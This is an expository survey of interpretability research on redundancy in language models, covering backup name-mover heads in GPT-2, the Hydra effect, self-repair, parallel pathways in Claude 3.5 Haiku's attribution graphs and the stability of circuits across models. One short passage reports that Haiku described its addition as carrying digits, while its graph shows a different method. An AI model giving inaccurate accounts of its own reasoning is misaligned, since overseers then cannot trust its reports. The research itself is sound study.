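A model's behavior often barely changes when researchers suppress a component that seemed essential. The model may have a different method for the same job, other components that do it the same way, or a backup that takes over only when the usual component is missing. GPT-2 small's IOI circuit contains all three. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads use different methods to signal that "John" is a repeat. The three name movers all do the same job in the same way, and backup name movers take on that job when researchers ablate them.

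Copies and backups respond differently to ablation. Suppose two heads each add 1.0 to the logit of "Mary". If a researcher ablates one, the other still adds 1.0, so the logit falls by 1.0. Now suppose one head adds 2.0, and a backup head adds 1.5 only if the first is ablated. Ablating the first head then lowers the logit by 0.5 rather than 2.0.

Because an idle backup leaves no trace in an attribution graph, Haiku's graphs are much better evidence about parallel pathways than about backup.

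### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku used several pathways on almost every prompt they studied. For instance, when the model names Michael Jordan's sport, features for Jordan promote basketball, while the word "sport" leads to features that promote sports in general.

The attribution graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has two routes to "Austin", and one could in principle supply the answer without the other. On the longer route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". On the shorter route, positive edges run directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. A model might learn this shortcut simply because the two cities often appear together in text.

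The answer depends on the state. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Haiku's "Texas" features for "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento". They also swapped in places that are not U.S. states, and some of these swaps required a stronger intervention, possibly because the features fit less naturally into a circuit that was handling states.

The results of inhibiting the other part of the longer route also matched the graph. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital but left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

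These tests are good evidence for the step through Texas but weaker evidence about the shortcut. The "Dallas" features were still active during the California swap, so their direct contribution to "Austin" was too weak to preserve the original answer. However, the researchers chose how strongly to activate "California", so the result does not show how much the shortcut normally contributes. Suppressing the "Dallas" features while holding the "Texas" features at their usual level would measure this, because any fall in the "Austin" logit would have to come from routes that bypass the "Texas" features.

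### Feedforward loops

Lindsey and colleagues call this arrangement a coherent feedforward loop, a term they borrow from biology. In a feedforward loop, one node affects another both directly and through an intermediate node. IEEE's *Network motifs* describes this loop as the most studied pattern in the networks that regulate genes.

The loop is coherent if both routes push the target in the same direction, as the two routes to "Austin" do, and incoherent if they push in opposite directions. For example, a component might raise a word's logit and also activate a later component that lowers that logit.

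Biologists usually call a pattern a motif only if it occurs more often than it would by chance. They count its occurrences in the real network and in many randomised versions, then compute

Z = (N_real − mean of N_random) / standard deviation of N_random

If a network has 300 feedforward loops and its randomised versions average 200 with a standard deviation of 20, for example, Z is 5.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers randomise the network. *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* (2020) argues that the standard methods make implicit assumptions, which make it harder to tell true motifs from arbitrary structures. IEEE also warns that a motif can result from the process that generated a network, even if it wasn't selected for a function.

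This warning applies strongly to attribution graphs. Their edges run only forward through the model, so any three mutually connected nodes form a feedforward loop. The residual stream also lets a feature act directly on any later layer, which makes these loops likely whatever the model is computing. A high Z-score would mean little unless the randomised graphs shared these properties. Even then, the score would describe only how the graph is wired, and researchers would still need interventions to find out what a particular loop does.

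### Adding 36 and 59

Addition in Haiku is a clearer case of two different methods working together. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the Anthropic team found one pathway that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit.

On the estimating pathway, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other pathway, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Neither result is enough alone, but together they can identify the answer. For example, if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, only 95 ends in 5.

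Both pathways contain what the team calls lookup table features, which respond to a combination of inputs, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. There is a mathematical reason why the model needs this intermediate step. Let f(a, b) be a feature's total input, minus its threshold, when the numbers are a and b. The feature is active when f is positive. Since each number contributes separately,

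f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1+4 and 2+3, so its input must be positive for both pairs. If each digit adds a fixed amount to that input, the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4 have the same total as the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3, because the same digits appear in the same positions. At least one of them must then be positive, so the feature would also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, which do not sum to 5. No single feature can therefore compute the sum directly from separate digits. The model can first recognise particular pairs of digits and then combine the pairs that have the same sum.

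Steering experiments showed that the two pathways do different work and are not copies of one method. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit pathway weakened, the estimate stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91. Both answers were still in the nineties but had the wrong last digit. Suppressing the approximate features of the two numbers instead weakened the estimate and did not affect the last-digit pathway.

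The last-digit pathway also works outside explicit sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, whose last digit matches that of 9+9=18.

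When asked how it added 36 and 59, Haiku said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for its answer contained the same two pathways as before, so its explanation did not describe the method in the graph.

### Can the transcoder create parallel paths?

A graph can have more paths than the model has mechanisms. The simplest reason is that features are often narrower than the concepts people have in mind. For instance, one of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in the state. If it and a more general "Texas" feature both promote "Austin", the graph has two edges, but they may reflect only one mechanism.

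A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also add a shortcut the model does not have. Suppose the model uses A to compute B in layer 5, then uses B to compute C in layer 12. The CLT has to reproduce both layers' outputs with as little feature activity as possible. Since its features can write to every later layer, a single early feature for A could write both B and C, giving the graph a direct route from A to C. If another feature captured part of the step through B, the graph would contain a feedforward loop where the model has only a chain.

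*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small artificial model whose true circuit is known. It shows that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) could turn a multi-step circuit into a sum of one-step circuits with the same behaviour, and that common sparsity penalties could encourage this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where CLTs and single-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

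This process could have created the direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin". The step through Texas is better supported, because the bias works against finding intermediate steps and because the state swaps changed the output of Haiku itself. Repeating the analysis with single-layer transcoders would test whether the shortcut remains.

The addition result is also unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder. Some interventions changed the last digit of the answer but preserved its approximate size. If the transcoder had merely split one mechanism into many features, suppressing different features should mostly have weakened the same answer. The exact number of pathways is less certain, since another dictionary might divide the estimate or the last-digit calculation differently.

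### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated the three they had found all at once and expected the model to do much worse at IOI, but its score fell by only 5%. They then looked again for heads that directly affected the output and called the eight most influential ones backup name movers.

Wang and colleagues grouped these heads by their response to the ablation, though the heads behaved differently from one another in the undisturbed model. Four already behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both. Another favoured the first "John", and the last seemed to copy the subject of the current clause.

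Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the name movers by the effect of ablating each one while the name movers were intact. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head only 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew once the name movers were removed raised the figure to 94%, but researchers must already know which heads to remove.

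### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. A model trained this way might learn not to depend on any one component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that dropout is not necessary by reporting similar backup behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without it.

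Researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured two effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

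In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. The researchers named this effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some later MLP layers also normally lowered the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to show why both responses hide the effect of an ablation. Suppose a component contributes x, which normally equals u, and a later component adds f, so that the output is

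y = x + f

If the later component erases whatever the first one writes, then f = −x and y is always 0. If the later component is a backup, then f is 0 while the first component works and u when the first is ablated, so y is always u. Ablating the first component leaves y unchanged in both cases, but only the backup replaces the missing contribution.

In the real model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. The size of the response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation. By that depth, almost all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less rather than attention layers taking over. The name "Hydra effect" therefore fits the earlier layers better than it fits layer 23.

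### How normalisation alone can repair a loss

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

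Researchers found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcorrected, and the correct token's logit rose after they removed a head that had been increasing it.

Some of this repair requires no other component to change its output. It comes from the final normalisation step, where the model divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to the stream's size. A head that promotes the correct token often writes in a similar direction to other components, so ablating it usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides everything else by a smaller number, S′, and the remaining contributions grow. The resulting change is

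Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and ablating the head raises S/S′ from 1 to 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Normalisation makes up for 0.29 of the missing 0.5, more than half, although the stream's size changed by only about 2%.

Rushing and Nanda isolated this effect in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no attention or MLP layer comes after the ablated head. For the tokens on which one such head had the largest direct effect, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text made S/S′ greater than 1 in about 91% of cases. Replacing it with its average output did so in about 99%, and replacing it with zero did so in all of them. Part of the apparent repair is therefore an artifact of the experiment, and the size of that part depends on the type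 of ablation.

Across models, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of the direct effect lost when a head was ablated, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure only as a rough guide. Attribution graphs hold the normalisation factors fixed, so they omit this kind of repair.

### Losing an opponent along with the head

The MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues saw erasing the top answer form an incoherent feedforward loop with the attention layers. An attention layer raises a token's logit and also triggers an MLP layer that lowers it. Ablating the attention layer removes both effects, so the logit falls by less than the attention layer's direct effect.

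Rushing and Nanda traced much of this response to small numbers of MLP neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons differed between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

The negative name movers in GPT-2 small behave similarly, lowering the logit of "Mary" less when researchers ablate the name movers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues more generally that apparent self-repair reflects opposition already present in the intact model. It proposes a law relating a head's response to the size of the intervention. In the IOI circuit, all seven heads that followed this law were sources of this opposition, not replacements for the ablated heads.

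Weaker opposition and real backup can also occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten of Pythia-410M's retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, one after another. As it removed more of them, the backup response grew and copy suppression fell almost to zero.

The study then left the retrieval heads in place and removed their direct contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads. The backup heads hardly responded, and some contributed slightly less. Their activation must therefore depend at least partly on effects of the ablation other than the loss of direct input from the retrieval heads.

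Newer models may have a form of opposition between layers that GPT-2 lacks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 would mean they were unrelated. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

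Even without ablation, layers correct the contribution of the layer before them, mostly in the first two thirds of the layers. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Ablating a layer could therefore also remove part of the next layer's correction, which would look like self-repair. They did not study Haiku, so it is unknown whether its layers correct each other too.

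### Why would a model have backups?

McGrath and colleagues suggested, as a conjecture, that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would make backups useful at that stage. Without such a benefit, a component that works only after another fails would seem to waste capacity, because nobody ablates heads during normal use.

Rushing and Nanda offer a different explanation, in which backup heads have ordinary functions too. An earlier component might write a signal that a name is needed. The first suitable head supplies the name and writes a second signal that this is done, which stops later heads from supplying it too. If researchers ablate the first head, only the original signal is present, so a later head supplies the name. This explanation is part of what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, the idea that successive layers refine a prediction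 of the next token.

Several observations fit this account. GPT-2's backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text when nothing is ablated. They also began moving names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the earlier name movers normally read. One head in GPT-2 Medium contributed less after the researchers added its own output to its input, as though that output marked the work as already done.

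However, the explanation does not fit every component. S-inhibition heads do a specialised job in a longer circuit, and that job is hard to describe as one more improvement to a guess. Rushing and Nanda also mention that, anecdotally, induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to undergo self-repair.

### Signs of backup in Haiku

The induction experiment in Haiku, however, tentatively suggests that some heads compensate when others are disrupted. To stop the model from predicting "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to steer the inputs to roughly 3–10% of its heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many.

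Kamath and colleagues hypothesize that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head that had not been attending to it starts to do so, but they leave this for future work. Rushing and Nanda's result does not contradict the anecdote about induction heads, since they studied other models and measured direct effects on the logits.

Freezing attention leaves the MLP layers and final normalisation free to respond, so they cannot easily explain why steering fewer heads was enough. The difference probably depends on other heads changing where they attend, but those heads need not be backups. If Haiku has copy suppression heads like the one in GPT-2 small, weakening the prediction of "Sally" would make them attend to the name less and suppress it less. Freezing their attention would maintain the suppression, so researchers could stop the prediction by steering fewer heads, even without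 backup heads.

The experiment gives stronger evidence of ordinary redundancy. The researchers had to steer a group of heads even with the other heads frozen, which suggests that many heads help retrieve "Sally" in the undisturbed model.

Head loadings, which divide an edge among the heads that carry it, could help separate the two explanations. A backup head's positive loading on the edge from "Sally" should grow during steering, while a suppressing head's negative loading should shrink toward zero. Researchers could then ablate each suspected backup head twice, once in the undisturbed model and once while steering the main induction heads. Ablating a real backup head should have a much larger effect during steering.

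## Whether a task has one small circuit with one role per head

Wang and colleagues explained most of GPT-2 small's performance on IOI with 26 of its 144 attention heads, each in a named group. This suggests that other tasks may work the same way. If they do, researchers could find one circuit per task, label its heads, and expect the labels to hold on new prompts. Backup heads complicate this view because their role depends on whether other heads are working, but studies of larger GPT-2 and Pythia models provide good evidence for it.

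### The same heads on a second task

If heads have stable roles, those that solve IOI should play similar roles in other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tests this with a task called Colored Objects. After one worked example, a prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks what colour the pencil is. As in IOI, the model has to choose the answer from several candidates in the text. The paper uses GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on the task.

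They first found every group of heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which Wang and colleagues had examined only briefly. They then traced Colored Objects with path patching and kept the most important 2% of heads for each task. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover were only in the IOI circuit, while Colored Objects used three content gatherers, which resemble those in Chinchilla.

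The content gatherers attend to "pencil" and "color" in the question and direct the mover heads to the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. Blocking the same attention in random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

Two tasks don't always share this many heads. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit.

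GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only about half the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of just the wrong ones. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads responded as the IOI circuit predicts. This is strong evidence that inhibition heads and mover heads form a reusable unit, because the researchers used an explanation of one task to fix the model's errors on another.

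The experiment also shows that a head's label does not fully predict its effect in another task or model. Before the repair, the inhibition heads slightly hurt the model on Colored Objects, although they are essential for IOI. The negative movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name, but the one in GPT-2 Medium attends to the second mention of the wrong name and lowers that name's logit. It contributes more to the model's IOI score than any other head.

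### Stable algorithms with changing heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced the circuits for IOI and three other simple tasks across training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The Pythia models come with 154 saved versions from successive stages of training. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens regardless of model size, at about the time the model learned IOI.

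However, individual heads did not keep the same roles throughout training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head also lost its role just as another head took it on. The model's performance stayed stable through these changes.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm was also stable by measuring how much of each step depended on the expected heads. For example, suppose that ablating every earlier head that feeds the name movers lowers the IOI score by 2.0, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.4. The S-inhibition heads then account for 70% of that step. The measured figures were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They did not shift sharply when heads swapped roles.

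Larger Pythia models had similar figures, with some differences. For instance, Pythia-160M did not use duplicate-token heads for IOI, but the others did. The sequence of roles was therefore stable, while the heads filling them changed. This supports the idea that a role found in a small model may exist in a larger one, at least within a family trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

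### Tracing IOI one prompt at a time

All these circuits summarise many prompts. If the model used head A on half the prompts and head B on the other half, a circuit based on averages would contain both heads, even though the model never used both on the same prompt.

Franco and Crovella (2024) developed a way around this in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. They split a head's attention score into separate channels using the singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix:

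x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j = Σ_k σ_k (x_iᵀ u_k)(v_kᵀ x_j)

Each channel k matches a direction u_k at the current position with a direction v_k at the attended position, and a fixed number σ_k sets its strength. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels, but 20 or fewer usually accounted for nearly all of a large attention score, and often only two or three did. The channels that mattered varied with the text.

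Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) refined the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They start with the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head, they work out what every earlier component wrote into each of the head's channels, and call each contribution a signal. They rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight and remove them, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit, and the researchers repeat the process for the heads that wrote them.

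In the IOI study, the threshold was 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head could attend to, or 0.125 for 20 tokens. Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its attention on "Mary". If removing one signal lowers this to 0.30 and removing a second lowers it to 0.10, the search stops and the circuit includes both signals.

The method needs only one run of the model and no partner sentences, but it doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write its signal. Its threshold is a rule of thumb, and a lower one produces larger circuits.

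Franco and colleagues built 3,000 IOI sentences from 15 wordings, with 100 examples of each wording in both possible orders of the names. They traced the sentences that GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B each completed correctly. To compare two circuits, they computed the Jaccard distance

d = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of edges in the two circuits, each labelled with its channel. Two circuits of 150 edges with 100 in common have 200 distinct edges between them, so their distance is 0.5. The researchers then grouped circuits that were close together.

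GPT-2 small had two clear families of circuits, one for sentences that mention the right name first and one for sentences that mention it second. The wording made little difference. Pythia-160M had many smaller families that mostly followed the wording, with no consistent split by name order. Gemma partly separated the two orders, but several of its families mixed both orders and wordings. The idea that a task has a few recurring circuits therefore fits GPT-2 small well, but not all three models.

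### One head, different signals

GPT-2's two families use many of the same heads. For instance, both use name mover 9.9, but the signals that determine where it attends point in partly opposite directions in the two families.

In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct next word is "Kelly", the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 detects that mark. The mark can't identify the correct name when that name comes first, so the model then relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions from examples of text where each signal was strong, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

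A difference between two of Pythia's families is easier to explain. One wording has people "commuting to" a place, so the sentence has an extra "to". Pythia uses one head a second time to mark the later "to" as the one that introduces a recipient.

Comparing the circuits' edges and channels as well as their heads made the families more distinct, so a study that records only heads could miss much of the variation. Similarly, the multilingual model mGPT used mostly the same heads and MLP layers for IOI in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but its circuits grouped first by name order and then by language because many of the signals were specific to one language.

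These results matter for comparisons with Haiku because an attribution graph also covers one prompt. If Haiku's graphs vary more than expected from the IOI diagram, model size need not be the reason. GPT-2 small has two IOI circuits when researchers trace prompts separately, and Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size, has more. The single circuit probably comes partly from averaging across prompts. Gemma had the least orderly families and is by far the largest of the three models, but it also differs from the others in architecture and training, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

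### Different circuits may do the same thing

Two circuits with different edges might still perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by having five Pythia models copy from repeated sequences of tokens. They kept the task the same but varied how common the tokens were in the training data. They found 75 circuits with an automated method that removes edges one by one and keeps those that matter.

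Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the circuits alone recovered at least 99% of performance. Even repeated searches with equally common tokens produced different circuits. Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and their method correctly detected that the rules used different mechanisms.

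A difference in edges is therefore weak evidence of a difference in mechanism. This weakens the case for treating each of Pythia's wording families as a separate way to solve IOI. It weakens the case for GPT-2's two families less, because a head they share also received different signals in each. Makou and colleagues varied token frequency, not wording, and did not look at features inside components. A direct test would replace one family's signals with the other's and check whether the model still picks the right name.

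In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 repeatedly for different circuits, penalising each search for reusing edges from earlier ones. They found two circuits for indirect object identification (IOI), with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each gave the right name every time. The two shared only 96 edges, about as many as one would expect by chance. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of 20 circuits, only 11 appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one valid explanation among many.

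To pass the researchers' test, a circuit only had to rank the right name above the wrong one with all other connections set to zero. One circuit did this 86.7% of the time with three edges. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

Head 10.7 is the copy suppression head that lowers "Mary" in the intact model. Without its query and key inputs, it presumably attends equally to every position. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower "John" more. If this is what happens, the three-edge circuit gets the right answer by a different method than the intact model uses. The experiment shows that part of GPT-2 can do the task, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 normally does it that way.

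Circuits found under a stricter test overlap more. When Chen and colleagues used a search that rewarded circuits for matching the model's whole output distribution, any two IOI circuits shared at least 34% of their combined edges. The minimum was 6.4% when the circuits only had to get the name right. Some of the variety therefore comes from using an easy test, but a minimum overlap of 34% is still far from a unique circuit.

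The order of the names mattered here as well. When the researchers removed the three edges from IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. They also searched for new circuits without those edges and found none that handled both orders with more than 80% accuracy. But when they searched for a separate circuit for each order, they found good ones without those edges. A set of edges can therefore seem essential because two kinds of sentence were treated as one task.

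### How large is a circuit?

The rule behind IOI does not require many heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a one-layer model with two heads that solves a symbolic version of the task perfectly. GPT-2's IOI circuit must have 26 heads partly because real sentences require more processing, or because general training spreads work across a model.

Tigges and colleagues found that larger Pythia models had larger circuits. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of a model's performance. The number of components in that circuit correlated with model size at 0.72 for IOI and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the other tasks. This evidence comes from only a handful of models in one family. Circuit size also changed considerably during training, even when the algorithm stayed the same.

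The tracing method can affect the measured size of a circuit more than the model does. An earlier version of Franco and colleagues' method gave IOI circuits averaging 205 nodes in GPT-2 small and 688 in Gemma-2 2B. The refined version gave averages of 85 and 87, which removed most of the apparent growth, though the edge counts still differed, at 154 and 215.

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of the attention layers matters more than model size. In Pythia, each head has its own keys and values, while in Qwen2.5 several heads share them (grouped-query attention). Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance until a model had lost 80% of its performance. For IOI, this took two to five heads in Pythia and one in Qwen2.5. For induction, it took 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but only two to six in Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters.

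This measures how easily a circuit breaks, not how many components it has. A circuit with many components can still fail when one is removed. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical IOI head was in the first attention layer, where damage can affect everything that follows. The main control ablated random heads in the middle layers, so it doesn't rule out such general damage. Ablating a shared set of keys or values also disables several heads at once.

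The two families also have different training data, and Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of architecture would require matched models. Still, the results show that vulnerability to ablation does not necessarily spread over more heads as models grow. They provide little evidence about Haiku because its attention design is not public.

In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured circuit size on ordinary text instead of a chosen task. They worked backwards from the final token in ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, repeatedly adding the edge that contributed most to a node already in the circuit, and then ran each model with only those edges. About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the model's most likely next token, and about 1% recovered roughly 40–60% of the probability in its predictions.

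A circuit with such a small fraction of the model's edges can still be far too large for a person to label every part. In this study, an edge can be a single head moving information from one token to another. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million of these edges when it reads 100 tokens, so 0.1% is around 5,000.

The 0.1% circuits for two different texts typically shared about half of their combined components. Models also tended to need more edges when they were less certain of the next token, though the correlation was weak, averaging 0.22. Kervadec and colleagues found little dependence on model size between 7 and 14 billion parameters. They chose edges by contribution size without testing each edge's effect, so a better search might find smaller circuits.

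### Shared jobs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Haiku has no head count comparable to the 26 heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit. Heads are not nodes in its attribution graphs, and Kamath and colleagues named groups such as "concordance heads" and "opposite heads" after what they did on one or a few prompts. These names are more provisional than "name mover", which describes behaviour across many IOI sentences. Their experiments also suggest that individual jobs are spread over many heads. For example, they had to steer a large group of heads to stop Haiku from retrieving "Sally".

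Comparing only Haiku's pruned graphs, like comparing circuits by their edges, can underestimate how much the computations have in common. In the antonym example, 20 of 27 features were active on all three prompts (English, French and Chinese), but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other 17 were either inactive in at least one language or too weak there to survive pruning.

Counting the characters in a line is the clearest case of heads sharing a task in Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the length of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

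Several early-layer heads compute the character count together. Each gives only a rough estimate, but the sum of their outputs is much more precise. Later heads, called boundary heads, compare the count with the line width, and different ones respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line.

Suppose one boundary head responds most strongly with 5 characters left and another with 15. The first head might respond equally at 0 and 10 characters, so its activity alone could not distinguish the two cases. If the second head is also moderately active, 10 characters probably remain. GPT-2's name movers also work as a group, but each one raises the logit of "Mary" by itself. A boundary head also has a role that can be named, but its output is fully informative only when combined with the output of the others.

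### Are heads the right units?

One possible explanation for shared jobs is attention superposition, the idea that a model has more attention functions than heads, so it spreads each function over several heads and gives each head parts of several functions. The explanation for why single neurons respond to many unrelated things is similar.

Suppose a model has only two heads to implement functions A and B. Head 1 writes A + B and head 2 writes A − B. When both attend to the same token, their outputs add up to 2A and B cancels out. Someone who studied head 1 alone would think it performed both functions, and could not tell that B has no effect in this case.

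Finding one function spread over many heads does not establish superposition, because the heads might be copies of one another. Under superposition, the same head should also contribute to unrelated functions. Some heads do, such as the successor head in Pythia-1.4B that also completes acronyms. But a head could perform different functions in different texts without ever mixing them.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) tries to recover the underlying functions with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), a trained replacement for an attention layer. Lorsa has many more heads than the original layer, but only a few are active at each token. Each Lorsa head writes in a single direction, as a transcoder feature does, and groups of Lorsa heads share a QK circuit. Without the limit on active heads, such a group would be almost identical to an ordinary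 head. The learned QK circuits are not simply copies of the originals, so Lorsa can divide up attention differently from the model's own heads.

Lorsa heads are the attention nodes in the OpenMOSS team's graphs of Qwen3-1.7B. The team calls the combination of Lorsa and transcoders a complete replacement model. Judging by its label on Neuronpedia, the dictionary for the model's first layer has about 16,000 Lorsa heads, with 64 active at each token.

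The people who train the dictionary choose the number of Lorsa heads, so that number cannot be used to infer how many functions the model has. Training also leaves a substantial share of Lorsa's parameters unused. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) sharply reduced this share by initializing each group of Lorsa heads in the directions that the corresponding original head uses. This also made Lorsa a more accurate stand-in, but it ties the Lorsa heads more closely to the original heads at the start of training.

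IOI would be a good test of whether these finer units have more stable roles. Researchers could trace the 3,000 sentences in Qwen3-1.7B and check whether the same Lorsa heads recur across wordings and name orders. They would also need to intervene on the original model, since clear roles in the stand-in could result from how the stand-in was trained.

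## Separating the effect of model size from the effect of the method

GPT-2 small and Claude 3.5 Haiku differ greatly in size, and researchers studied them with different methods. When the two accounts differ, the cause could be the model, the method or both. To separate these effects, researchers have to change either the model or the method and keep the other the same.

A few studies come close to separating the two effects. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used patching to explain how GPT-2 small picks a plausible year to end a date range. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studied the same task and model with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Lieberum and colleagues applied patching to a larger model, Chinchilla, and Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied it to open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

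| | Patching and ablation | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Wang and colleagues (IOI); Hanna and colleagues (greater-than) | Goodfire (greater-than) |
| Large or production models | Lieberum and colleagues (multiple choice); Ma and Rui (rhyme) | Lindsey and colleagues (Haiku) |

The comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of either model size or method. The larger models also have different architectures and training data, and patching studies usually average over many prompts, while an attribution graph covers one.

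### How GPT-2 small picks a later year

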